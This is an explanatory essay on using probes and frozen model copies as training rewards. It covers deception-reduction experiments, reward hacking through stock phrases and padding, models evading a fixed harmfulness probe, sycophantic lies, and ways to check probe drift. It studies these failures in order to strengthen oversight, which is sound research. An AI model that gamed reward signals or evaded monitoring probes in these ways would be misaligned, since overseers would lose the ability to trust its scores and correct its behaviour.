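The figures are the share of deceptive answers, averaged over five training runs. Before training, all three models deceived Bob at least 98.8% of the time in the two new stories. Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference in the burglar story. MT-Bench scores, a measure of general ability, stayed about the same for Mistral and fell slightly for the other two, from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5.

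These are large changes in behaviour, even though the loss never referred to the answers. In terms of the two-dimensional case, the directions that training moved must have overlapped with those the models used to choose a room. So training through the second term can change behaviour.

It is less clear why behaviour changed. The loss taught each model to treat Bob's request as it would treat its own. A model that wants the expensive object would direct itself to the right room, so it now directs Bob there too. This could reflect a general disposition to be honest or a narrower habit of naming the room with the object someone is looking for, and both would give the same score on these stories.

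Mistral's results support the narrower explanation, since it became much more honest with the burglar but stayed almost entirely dishonest in the Treasure Hunt. The larger models did well in all three stories, but the stories are similar, each with two short answers, only one of which is deceptive. An abstract for a workshop version of the paper gives Mistral's deception rate as 95.2% before training and 15.9% after. The starting rate is more than 20 percentage points away from the full paper's figure, so the rate probably depends a good deal on the details of the test.

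The measured overlap doesn't follow behaviour closely either. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the average difference between the two sets of activations fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. In Gemma it stayed at 0.527, even though Gemma's deception rate fell by about 90 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and found that the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. This measure is reasonable because training had acted on the output of an attention layer, but they chose it after the first measure had shown no change.

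A network could bring the loss to zero by giving every prompt the same activations, which would destroy its ability to tell itself from anyone else. Pathak and colleagues guarded against the same weakness in their curiosity module. To check for it, the researchers told each model that it and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob thought the object was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time, so the models had not lost the distinction, at least in simple cases.

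By Nanda's standard this was an easy test, because nothing in the training of any of the language models rewarded deception, so becoming honest didn't conflict with anything else they were trained to do. In *Persona Vectors*, by contrast, the training data taught the unwanted trait.

Carauleanu and colleagues ran a harder experiment with small networks that moved two agents around a plane. Only the blue agent can see which of two landmarks is the real goal, so the red agent follows it. In the deceptive version of the game, blue earns reward when red ends up near the fake landmark, so it learns to lead red there before going to the goal. The researchers then trained this deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes with the same reward, but added a loss on the difference between its activations when red was out of range and when red was nearby. A second part of the loss kept its movements close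 to those of the original agent, to preserve its skill.

The blue agent came to behave much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive, although deception still earned more reward. But the added loss trained the network to respond the same way whether or not red was nearby. An agent that had stopped noticing red would head straight for the goal, just as an honest agent would, so their behavior in this game would look the same.

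The researchers had also used overlap as a detector before this extra training. Averaged over at least 500 episodes, it distinguished the deceptive agents from the honest ones every time. They describe it as hard to fake, but the agents in that comparison had never trained to raise their overlap, so we can't tell from this result whether it would still identify a deceptive agent that had.

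## Is it safer to read a frozen copy?

With a frozen copy, a policy can't raise its score by shifting its own activations, but it can still raise it by changing what it writes. Some wording will score well for reasons unrelated to the concept, and because the copy never changes, that wording will keep getting the same reward throughout training.

The harm depends on how large the readout's worst mistakes are, as well as on how often it makes them.

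### Searching for the readout's mistakes

Suppose a frozen probe scores answers for truthfulness, and a perfect judge could score the same answers. Put both scores on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, is 1. If the scores are jointly normal, which means roughly that they follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line, and their correlation is 0.8, then

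truth = 0.8 × reading + 0.6 × noise,

where the noise is independent of the reading and averages 0.

If the policy writes 32 answers and we keep the one with the highest reading, that reading will average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, assuming readings follow a bell curve. The noise adds nothing on average, so the chosen answer gains 0.8 × 2.07 = 1.66 standard deviations in truth. With 1,000 answers, the gains are 3.24 in the reading and 2.59 in truth. The reading exaggerates the improvement, but average truth always rises as the policy writes more answers.

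Real training often goes worse than this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, the gold score eventually fell. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent walks around, optimising a proxy reward past a certain point also lowered the true reward.

One possible reason is that very large errors are more common than they would be if errors followed a bell curve. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. Suppose that wording unrelated to truth inflates the reading by at least 10 in one answer in 100, by at least 100 in one in 1,000, by at least 1,000 in one in 10,000, and so on. The answers with inflated readings would be no truer than average.

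With 32 answers, there is a 72% chance that none contains the wording, in which case the gain in truth is 1.66, as before. Otherwise an inflated answer wins and the gain is roughly zero, so the average gain is about 1.2. With 100 answers, the average drops to about 0.7. With 1,000, an inflated answer almost always wins, and the average gain is close to zero even though the winning reading is usually above 100. An ordinary accuracy test would barely show the problem, because 99 in 100 answers are unaffected.

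Capping each reading at 2 limits the damage, because inflated answers can then only tie with the best ordinary ones. About 31% of the answers at the cap are inflated, and the rest average 1.9 on truth, so a random choice among all the answers at the cap gains about 1.3 on truth, even with thousands of answers.

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers that the starting policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can take a phrase the policy rarely used and make it appear in every answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy saw this happen in a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown puzzles using a probe that scored 0.98 at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They applied the probe to a copy of the policy, which they updated to the latest weights each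 round.

Over 100 updates, the probe's average reading rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the average score from an exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Nothing seemed wrong for about the first 30 updates. A second run started from an earlier version of the model than the one whose solutions had trained the probe. In that run, the reading and the checker's score diverged almost at once, and the share of correct first answers fell from 29% to 7%.

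Yeung and Ramaswamy traced the second failure to stock phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step". In the probe's training data, solutions with these phrases were more often right (a correlation of 0.32). By the end of the run, every solution was full of them and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the policy wrote a methodical introduction and then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

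Each reload let changes in the policy's activations reach the probe, so this wasn't a pure test of freezing. But the stock phrases would have received undeservedly high scores from a permanently frozen copy too. Multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's score prevented the collapse by capping the reward for a wrong answer at 0.1. This fix requires an exact checker, and probe rewards are most useful for tasks that don't have one.

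Too little training data can cause the same failure. In *Value Internalization* (2024), an agent learned an internal model of a caregiver's rewards and then trained on that model after the caregiver had left. When the model had learned from only a twelfth of the usual data, the agent learned to move in loops, and its internal reward kept rising while the agent reached fewer of the caregiver's goals.

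### Reinforcement learning from feature rewards

The most detailed evidence for a frozen reader is the February 2026 work on feature rewards by Prasad and colleagues. All seven authors work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in the result.

They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model tuned to follow instructions, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. They started with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemma wrote four answers to each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer. Gemini then checked every claim twice with web search, and they kept a label only if both checks agreed. Of nearly 5 million claims, Gemini marked 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

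For each unsupported claim, Gemma then wrote a short continuation of the answer that maintained, corrected or retracted the claim. Gemini graded 69% of the retractions as successful, but found that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error.

The researchers used all these labels to fit four probes to the starting model's activations:

- The localization probe finds the tokens that make up a single claim.
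- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right claim.

Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. The frozen starting model processes the answer, and the localization and classification probes flag claims that have at least a 70% probability of being false.
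3. The policy writes 32 responses to each selected claim.
4. The frozen model processes each response, and the correction or retraction probe scores it. The frozen model also gives written verdicts on whether the response is legible and on topic.
5. The training algorithm makes the better-scoring responses more likely.

In outline, the reward is a product:

reward = legible × on topic × probe score.

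Under the exact rules, an illegible or badly formatted response earns −0.2. A response earns 0 if it is vague, mentions the exercise itself, or maintains the claim. Any other response earns the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. This limit works like the cap in the calculation above.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers made retractions worth less. They subtracted a number λ from the retraction probe's score and multiplied the result by 0.65. After each update, λ changed according to

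λ_new = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4).

If 60% of the responses were retractions, λ would rise by 0.04. With λ at 0.1, a retraction that scored 0.9 would earn (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52, while a specific correction with the same score would earn the full 0.9.

Without such an adjustment, the policy might have ended up retracting everything. At the start of training, it successfully retracted 13% of the false claims that the probes had caught and corrected 4%. After 60 updates, it retracted half but corrected fewer than 3%. By the end of training, after 360 updates, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. Gemini judged the retractions and corrections using web search, so the improvement was more than a rise in the probe's score.

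### What the 58% consists of

The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations (false claims) on 999 test questions. That figure is for the whole system, in which probes monitor the policy as it writes an answer, interrupt it at a suspicious claim, and insert its correction or retraction into the text. The system chooses each insertion from 32 candidates, mainly by probe score. The published averages over three runs show where the reduction comes from.

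| Stage | False claims per answer | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy, writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy, with corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 45% |
| After counting the errors that the insertions resolve or create | 7.4 | 58% |

Only the first 10 points come from a policy that makes fewer false claims by itself. A user who ran the trained model without the probes would get only this improvement.

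Another 35 points come from how the insertions affect the rest of the answer. Once the text contains a correction, later claims are less likely to build on the error, and the policy may also become more cautious in general. Much of this effect doesn't depend on the training, since interrupting the untrained model in the same way produces a 24.9-point reduction, according to Prasad and colleagues' summary on Goodfire's website.

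The last 13 points come from the insertions themselves, which resolve about 3.1 false claims per answer and spoil about 0.9 true ones. The calculation subtracts that damage.

With the same monitoring, the untrained model achieved a total reduction of about 31%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples used to train the correction and retraction probes achieved a 39.4% reduction in a single run but did not improve uninterrupted writing. The probe reward therefore did better than imitating the labelled examples, but monitoring accounts for more than half of the headline reduction.

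The probes mistakenly flag about one true claim per answer. Before training, the model stood by more than a third of these claims when it had to reconsider them, but afterwards it stood by almost none. This happened because of a flaw in the reward. Maintaining a claim always earned 0, so the model learned to back down whenever the system challenged it, whether or not it had been right. If this habit carried over to ordinary conversation, a user could talk the model out of a true statement just by questioning it.

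### Side effects, costs and limits

A policy can easily reduce its false claims by making fewer claims of any kind, but this policy's uninterrupted answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, almost the same as the 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison, Gemini rated the trained policy's answer better 50.9% of the time.

Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The MATH benchmark scores, 23.3 before training and 23.0 after, are hard to interpret. Google reports 83.8 for the same starting model, so the test software probably missed most of the correct answers.

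The researchers also used the probes to choose among responses from the untrained model. With one response per claim, Gemini judged that 17% of the caught errors had been properly corrected or retracted. Choosing from 32 responses raised this to 31%, and choosing from 256 raised it to 34%. The gain slowed but didn't reverse, so there was no sign of heavy-tailed errors within this range. Using Gemma's written ratings of its own responses to choose from 256 gave only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on those written ratings made the policy hallucinate more.

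Gemini is a weak point because it both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the results, with the same prompts and tools. A consistent mistake by Gemini would therefore look like success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes gross errors unlikely, but a separate grader would have been a stronger test.

Probes are much cheaper than Gemini. Using them to compute the rewards for the first 300 updates took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors and cost $3,818. Using Gemini for the same 9.8 million judgements would have cost at least $344,064 in web searches alone. Goodfire's summary gives a lower figure for the probes, roughly $2,500 for all 360 updates. Neither figure for the probes includes the labels they were trained on. To produce those labels, Gemini checked claims in batches of ten and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. This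 would cost about $58,000 at the same price per search, assuming one paid search per request. The saving is still large, especially if a developer can reuse the probes, but the labels probably cost far more than the reward computation.

The monitoring system also missed 44% of the false claims in interrupted answers. Of the claims it flagged, 85% were false. About 3% of answers went badly off course after a mistaken insertion. In one, the policy was explaining a US legal case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, when it wrongly wrote that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

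Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might learn to evade the probes with further optimisation. They credit both the frozen copy and the constraints that keep the text natural for preventing this over 360 updates, so the experiment doesn't establish that freezing alone would have been enough. The optimisation pressure was also only moderate. On test answers, the trained policy's next-token probabilities differed from the starting model's by a KL divergence of less than 0.02 per token, although the corrections and retractions that training targeted may have changed more.

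No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026. The closest comparison is the probe reward for science answers by Xie and colleagues at New York University and Yale. It supports the general method but not the result on hallucinations, and it has a similar weakness, since GPT-4o both supplied the probe's labels and graded the trained policy. A manual audit of 600 GPT-4o labels on a related dataset found 90.9% weighted agreement.

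### Images and robots

Researchers were using frozen networks as rewards for simulated robots several years before feature rewards. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, turns an image into a vector i and a text into a vector t. A trainer can describe a task in words and reward the robot for making the camera image match:

r = (i·t) / (‖i‖ ‖t‖).

This number is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For example, if t = (1, 0), an image with i = (0.6, 0.8) gets a reward of 0.6, and one with i = (0.8, 0.6) gets 0.8. Nobody has to label examples of the task, because CLIP has already learned how words relate to pictures.

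In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde and colleagues found that CLIP rewards agreed closely with true rewards and were good enough to teach most of the tasks they tried. Larger CLIP models gave better rewards, and a simulated humanoid learned the main tasks only with the largest one then publicly available. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used an unmodified CLIP model to train a single agent that could pursue thousands of goals given in words. *FuRL* (2024) treats the scores of image-text models as "fuzzy" rewards.

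A visual reward can also rise while the policy still fails at its task. *What Matters to You?* (2023) trained a robot policy on a reward learned from human preferences. After 350 rounds of training, the policy scored highly on that reward, but its true success rate was still near zero.

*CriticHack* (2026) describes a less obvious failure with more recent visual reward models. A simulated robot had to open a drawer while ignoring a distractor. Training on Robometer, one of these reward models, made the robot succeed more often, but also made it fail more often by acting on the wrong object. The success rate alone would have suggested that the reward was working. In five comparison runs that used the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures did not increase. Perhaps Robometer rewarded the robot when something opened,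 and its scores depended too little on which object it was.

The Robometer policies had also moved about as far from their starting point, measured by KL divergence, as policies whose reward didn't cause this problem. Limiting how far a policy moves may therefore fail to prevent this kind of error, and measuring that distance wouldn't reveal it.

CLIP and Robometer are separate from the policy, but *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) uses the internal features of the policy itself, a robot-control network called Octo-Base. A sparse autoencoder split the network's activations into features. Some tracked the task and its current phase, and a small pilot linked some to the outcome. The experimenters did not change the network's weights. At each decision point, they generated several short action sequences and carried out the one with the highest feature score.

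The chosen actions scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed the task in only one of four test episodes. Choosing actions at random, or by random features, did equally well. Octo succeeded in all four when it acted normally, and in three when the experimenters sampled its actions by hand. Four episodes are too few to measure a success rate, so the result is only suggestive. No weights changed, so training can't have altered the representation. Apparently the features could describe what the robot was doing but weren't good enough for choosing its next action.

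### When a live scorer did better

A frozen reader is not always safer. Zhao and colleagues compared frozen and live self-certainty, and the results did not favour the frozen version.

Around update 100, the policy scored by a frozen copy of the starting model learned the trick of following its answer with another problem that it had already solved. Its responses suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. The run with the live scorer stayed stable.

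The trick works because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose the real answer has 200 tokens with an average score of 10, and the policy adds 300 tokens of predictable text with an average score of 20. The new average is (200 × 10 + 300 × 20) / 500 = 16, although the answer hasn't changed.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a live signal prevents exploitation because it changes along with the policy. This explanation is incomplete because easy text should also be predictable to a live scorer. The policy may become confident about its ordinary answers too, which would make padding less of an advantage. The comparison also covers only one set-up. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small mathematics model trained with live self-certainty collapsed after about 200 updates, and a general model trained on science questions failed completely. The live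 scorer in Zhao and colleagues' comparison may therefore have only delayed the problem.

Majority voting gives the opposite result. The live signal led to collapse, while Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by computing the majority answers in advance with the untrained model. But they froze a list of answers, which leaves much less to exploit than a frozen scorer. If the stored answer is £100, the policy is rewarded for answering £100, and adding an extra solved problem to its response doesn't increase the reward. A frozen scorer accepts any text, including text unlike anything researchers tested it on.

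This may also explain why feature rewards held up better than frozen self-certainty. The frozen Gemma scored short responses to specific claims, and the reward rules penalised anything too long or off topic. A response with an unrelated solved problem attached would probably have received no reward.

However, Shafayat and colleagues point out that training a model on a single round of stored majority labels, as earlier methods did, could improve it only as far as those labels allowed. A frozen reader has a similar limit.

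### A copy that falls behind

Suppose a frozen copy dates from before an election, and the policy has since learned who won. When the policy correctly names the new president, a truth probe on the copy may give the answer a low score because it conflicts with what the copy learned. Training would then discourage a true answer. As the policy improves, this could happen more often, and it would become harder to tell the policy's discoveries from its mistakes.

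The policy's style can also drift away from the text the probe was trained on. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's second run, the probe didn't match the policy even at the start, and the reading failed almost immediately. But that starting policy was also weaker, so the mismatch may not be the only cause.

How quickly a frozen copy becomes outdated depends on the training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that several models' activations on a set of safety prompts hardly changed after reinforcement learning. Their average cosine similarity with the original activations was at least 0.9998, where 1 means identical directions. Models trained to imitate another model's outputs had changed much more, with similarities between 0.79 and 0.96. A frozen copy might therefore give accurate readings throughout a short run of reinforcement learning but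 poor ones after longer or more varied training.

The frozen copy can be replaced from time to time. Zhao and colleagues expect larger runs of their method to need this, or a mixture of frozen and live scoring. But a probe fitted to the old copy may not suit the new one. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted to the starting model scored 0.864 on that model and 0.714 on a later version that had trained on a coding reward. Fitting a new probe to the later version raised the score only to 0.792. Replacing the copy therefore means refitting the probe too, and some of the information may still have become harder to read.

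Refitting also requires new labels, ideally for the new policy's own outputs, which reduces the effort saved by using a probe. Each replacement also brings any drift in the policy's activations into the reward all at once.

Prasad and colleagues also suggest sending a case to a stronger, more resource-intensive verifier when the probe's score is uncertain. This could rescue some true answers that the probe misses because the frozen copy is out of date. It would do little about text that exploits the probe, because such text earns its reward by getting a confident score and so would rarely be sent to the verifier.

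## How can one check that a readout still measures its concept?

Before replacing a frozen copy or refitting a probe, a trainer needs to know whether the old readout still measures its concept. A rising reward isn't enough to determine this, so the trainer needs other evidence, starting with what the probe measured before training.

### What a probe's accuracy establishes

A probe can score well because it has learned the task from its labels, even if the network does not represent the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it for each occurrence, so "run" might always count as an adjective. No network could have learned these labels in advance,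 so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy, but it made the result much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could have memorised most of the answers. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

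*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels, since the activations contain each word's identity, which determines the label. Control tasks suit properties of single words, but Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, which include truth and honesty.

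One check is to shuffle the real labels within groups that share an obvious feature, fit control probes to the shuffled labels, and see whether the real probe does better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether activations copied from one point in a model's reasoning will help it solve a task. Activations from earlier points help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The paper therefore shuffles labels among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. For an honesty probe, a trainer could shuffle labels among answers of similar length or on the same topic.

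A classifier that sees only the text provides another baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares probes with such a classifier on prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", which share the same alarming word. It measures AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on these prompts and by 0.03 to 0.20 on a second set. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in the second set that merely sounded harmful. A policy trained on such a probe could earn some of its reward by avoiding alarming words.

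### Truth probes on unfamiliar lies

High accuracy on one kind of lie doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the others. But the probes did little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer for the one a supposedly expert user prefers.

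A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the activations contained the information, but probes trained on narrower sets had missed it. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, seems to make this information harder to find. Probes trained on standard true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

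Some other failures become less common in stronger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether truth probes still work on negated statements. They failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Still, the failure on sycophantic lies occurred in a model of that size, so scale alone hasn't solved the problem.

A useful test of a readout includes cases where the correct score for the concept differs from the correct score for its likely substitutes, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends. If a truth probe might be detecting what the user expects to hear, the test should include true statements that the user doesn't expect. A trainer should also record the probe's test scores before training. Before the model had trained against any probe, the deception probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*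 had an AUC of 0.99 on its own dataset but only 0.73 on MASK, a test of lying under pressure. Someone who first measured the 0.73 after training might wrongly blame the training.

### Information that a model has but may not use

A probe is trained separately from the model, so its success doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained networks on data in which a property never varied and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the networks' activations.

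To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers often delete the probe's direction while the model runs. If w has length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that deleting what a probe reads doesn't show whether the model needed the information, whether performance drops sharply or not at all. Suppose a network stores one fact twice, so that h is (1, 1) when the fact is true and (0, 0) when it is false, and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0), so a new probe can still read the fact from the second entry. Performance may collapse or stay the same, depending on which entry the later layers use. In Jiang's experiments on small networks, new probes almost always recovered the original accuracy after such a deletion.

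A stronger test repeats the process, fitting a new probe and deleting its direction each time, until no linear probe beats chance or the experimenter reaches a preset limit. The experimenter then runs the model without any of those directions. As a control, the experimenter deletes the same number of random directions, because large deletions damage the model regardless of what they remove.

Jiang applied this to two small pretrained language models that had learned to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. Deleting the probes' directions removed 71% and 89% of the models' above-chance accuracy, while deleting random directions removed less than 3%. The models therefore needed directions that looked unimportant when deleted one at a time. But in one run, a smaller network still solved the task even though no linear probe could read the answer at the chosen layer any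 more. These tasks are simple, and a concept like honesty may not be as easy to isolate.

Experimenters can also add a direction instead of deleting it. When Ying and colleagues added a truth direction specific to one kind of statement, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Adding the direction that worked across all kinds of statement made performance slightly worse, so the best detector may be a poor training target. If a trainer backpropagates through a live probe for that general direction, the score could rise without the answers improving, as in the two-dimensional case where w·b was 0.

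### How much fine-tuning moves a representation

Activations drift even when no probe contributes to the reward, so a trainer needs to know how much drift is normal before attributing any of it to the probe reward.

The movement often has little effect on the readout. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* cites two 2024 studies which found that fine-tuning mostly keeps a model's existing computations and adds to them. It then applies probes for harmful requests from four base models, unchanged, to two later versions of each model. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but AUC on the main test changed by no more than 0.027. In the versions trained to imitate another model, directions for unrelated properties turned by similar amounts, so the movement wasn't specific to harmfulness.

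Other probes fail quickly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The paper calls this drift and separates it from collapse, in which newly fitted probes fail too because the information has gone. To repair drift, the experimenters ran the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a map

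h_old ≈ A·h_new + c,

where A is a matrix and c is a constant vector. Reading the new activations through this map restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases. Fitting it requires no labels, so it is a cheap way to find out whether a probe has failed only because the activations have moved. Rotation explained about half of the drift.

A model can also keep a representation but change how it uses it. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models represent the authorship of a text before and after post-training. Probes on the text's tokens changed little, but probes at the final position, where the model forms its answer, transferred only partially between the two versions. Copying activations from one version into the other, one set of positions at a time, showed that the positions after the text carried the difference between the versions from the middle layers onward. Many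 truth probes read the final token, so they may be reading the part of the representation that post-training changes most.

### Checks after training

The most direct check is to collect fresh answers from the trained policy and have people, or a model with tools, label them without seeing the probe's scores. This measures behaviour, so it can reveal a policy that has learned to score well on the probe without behaving as intended. It misses whatever the labellers can't recognise, and any mistake they share with the people or models who labelled the probe's training data. It can also miss rare failures. If labellers find no dishonest answers in a random sample of 300, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

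To check whether the reading itself has changed, the trainer should run the same labelled texts through the starting model and the trained one, and apply the old probe to both sets of activations. If the trained model wrote new texts for the test, a fall in accuracy might only mean that the policy now writes harder cases. The surrounding prompt can also affect the probe's score. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) adapted models by changing their prompts and found that an old probe's score fell from between 0.77 and 0.83 to between 0.16 and 0.73. Padding of the same length had a similar effect, so much of the fall may have been unrelated to what the prompts taught.

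Whether a probe still seems to work also depends on the measure used. Suppose a probe's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1.5 on harmful answers and −1.5 on harmless ones, and any reading above 0 raises an alarm. The probe catches 93% of the harmful answers. If training lowers every reading by 3, it catches only 7%, but its AUC stays at 0.98 because the readings keep the same order. This shift would ruin the probe as an alarm but do much less harm to a policy gradient reward, because subtracting the average reward cancels a uniform shift.

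Something close to this happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* when the probes stayed fixed. The readings on harmful and harmless answers both fell until the probe stopped flagging harmful ones, while the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40. (Before this training, the researchers had removed one model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the other had never had training to refuse them.)

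Fitting a new probe to the trained model can show whether the model has lost the concept or now represents it differently. In those experiments, after the models were trained against a fixed linear probe, new linear probes had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The models had evaded the old probe, but new probes could still detect harmfulness.

A new probe's success can be misleading too. The main test used held-out answers from an existing dataset, so it doesn't show that a new probe would catch every harmful answer the trained model might write. In one example, the model responded to a request about bombs with a recipe for a "bomb" dish. The answer was harmless, but a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it may have been partly detecting the topic.

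Comparing the directions of the old and new probes requires similar care. The ordinary cosine treats every entry of the activations alike, including entries that barely vary and so hardly affect the score. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by Σ, the table of variances and covariances of the activations:

cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv).

Suppose the old probe is w = (1, 3), the new one is v = (1, −3), and the two activation entries vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. Weighting each entry by its variance gives a cosine of (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, because both probes rely mainly on the first entry. Across pairs of truth datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

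Intervening on the old direction tests whether it still affects behaviour. If adding it used to raise the share of honest answers by 30 percentage points and now raises it by 2, the model no longer uses the direction in the same way. The result is hard to interpret without the figure from before training and a comparison with random directions of equal length. The test can also miss a second copy of the information, as in Jiang's example.

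The trainer can keep some probes out of training, ideally ones that use different layers and data. If the training probe's score improves a lot and the others' scores don't, the policy has probably exploited the training probe. Agreement is less informative, since all the probes may miss the same cases or have been trained on the same mistaken labels.

### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, an honesty probe has an AUC of 0.94 on 1,000 labelled answers. The trainer uses it as a live reward, then runs the same answers through the trained model. The old probe's AUC is now 0.70, while a new probe, fitted to the trained model and tested on held-out answers, has an AUC of 0.93.

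The trained model still represents the difference between these honest and dishonest answers in a form that a linear probe can read, but the old probe no longer reads it well. The texts are the same, so the activations must have changed. The trainer should stop using the old probe and distrust its recent readings. If the new probe had also scored 0.70, the information would have become harder to read, at least for a linear probe.

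We can't tell from the three scores whether the policy became more honest, or whether the probe reward caused the change. To find out, we need independent labels for fresh answers and a comparison run with the same training but no probe in the reward.

| Dishonest answers after training | Old probe's AUC in the comparison run | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.71 | The policy became more honest, and ordinary drift made the probe outdated |
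| 6% | 0.93 | The policy became more honest, but the probe reward also moved the activations |
| 29% | 0.93 | The probe reward moved the activations without improving behaviour |
| 29% | 0.71 | Ordinary drift spoiled the reward before the policy learned much from it |

The trainer should also test the new probe on labelled answers from the trained policy. If the probe scored 0.93 on the original 1,000 answers but 0.65 on the policy's answers, the policy might have learned to write lies that even the new probe misses. Running the checks throughout training would show when the old probe began to fail, and therefore how much of the training used a bad signal.

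### The transfer test of the feature rewards

Prasad and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the policy they had trained with feature rewards. The policy wrote 32 responses to each suspicious claim, and the reward probes helped choose the best one. They did this once with activations from the starting model and once with activations from the trained policy. By Gemini's judgment, the rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same, so the probes seem to have ranked the responses about equally well in both cases.

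The test used only one training run. It may also not be very sensitive, because dropping the choice among 32 responses made the whole system only slightly worse. If the policy's responses were already good, a damaged probe might still have chosen successful ones.

The monitoring probes provide a second check, since the policy earned no reward for changing their scores. Their error rates on the trained policy's interrupted answers correspond to a precision of 0.85 (the share of flags that were correct) and a recall of 0.56 (the share of false claims caught). When the system left the corrections out of the text, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61. It is hard to tell whether training made these probes worse, because the classification probe's earlier AUC of 0.94 is a different measure and was obtained under different conditions. It used the starting model's activations and claims that Gemini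 had already marked out, while in the final test another probe had to find the claims first.

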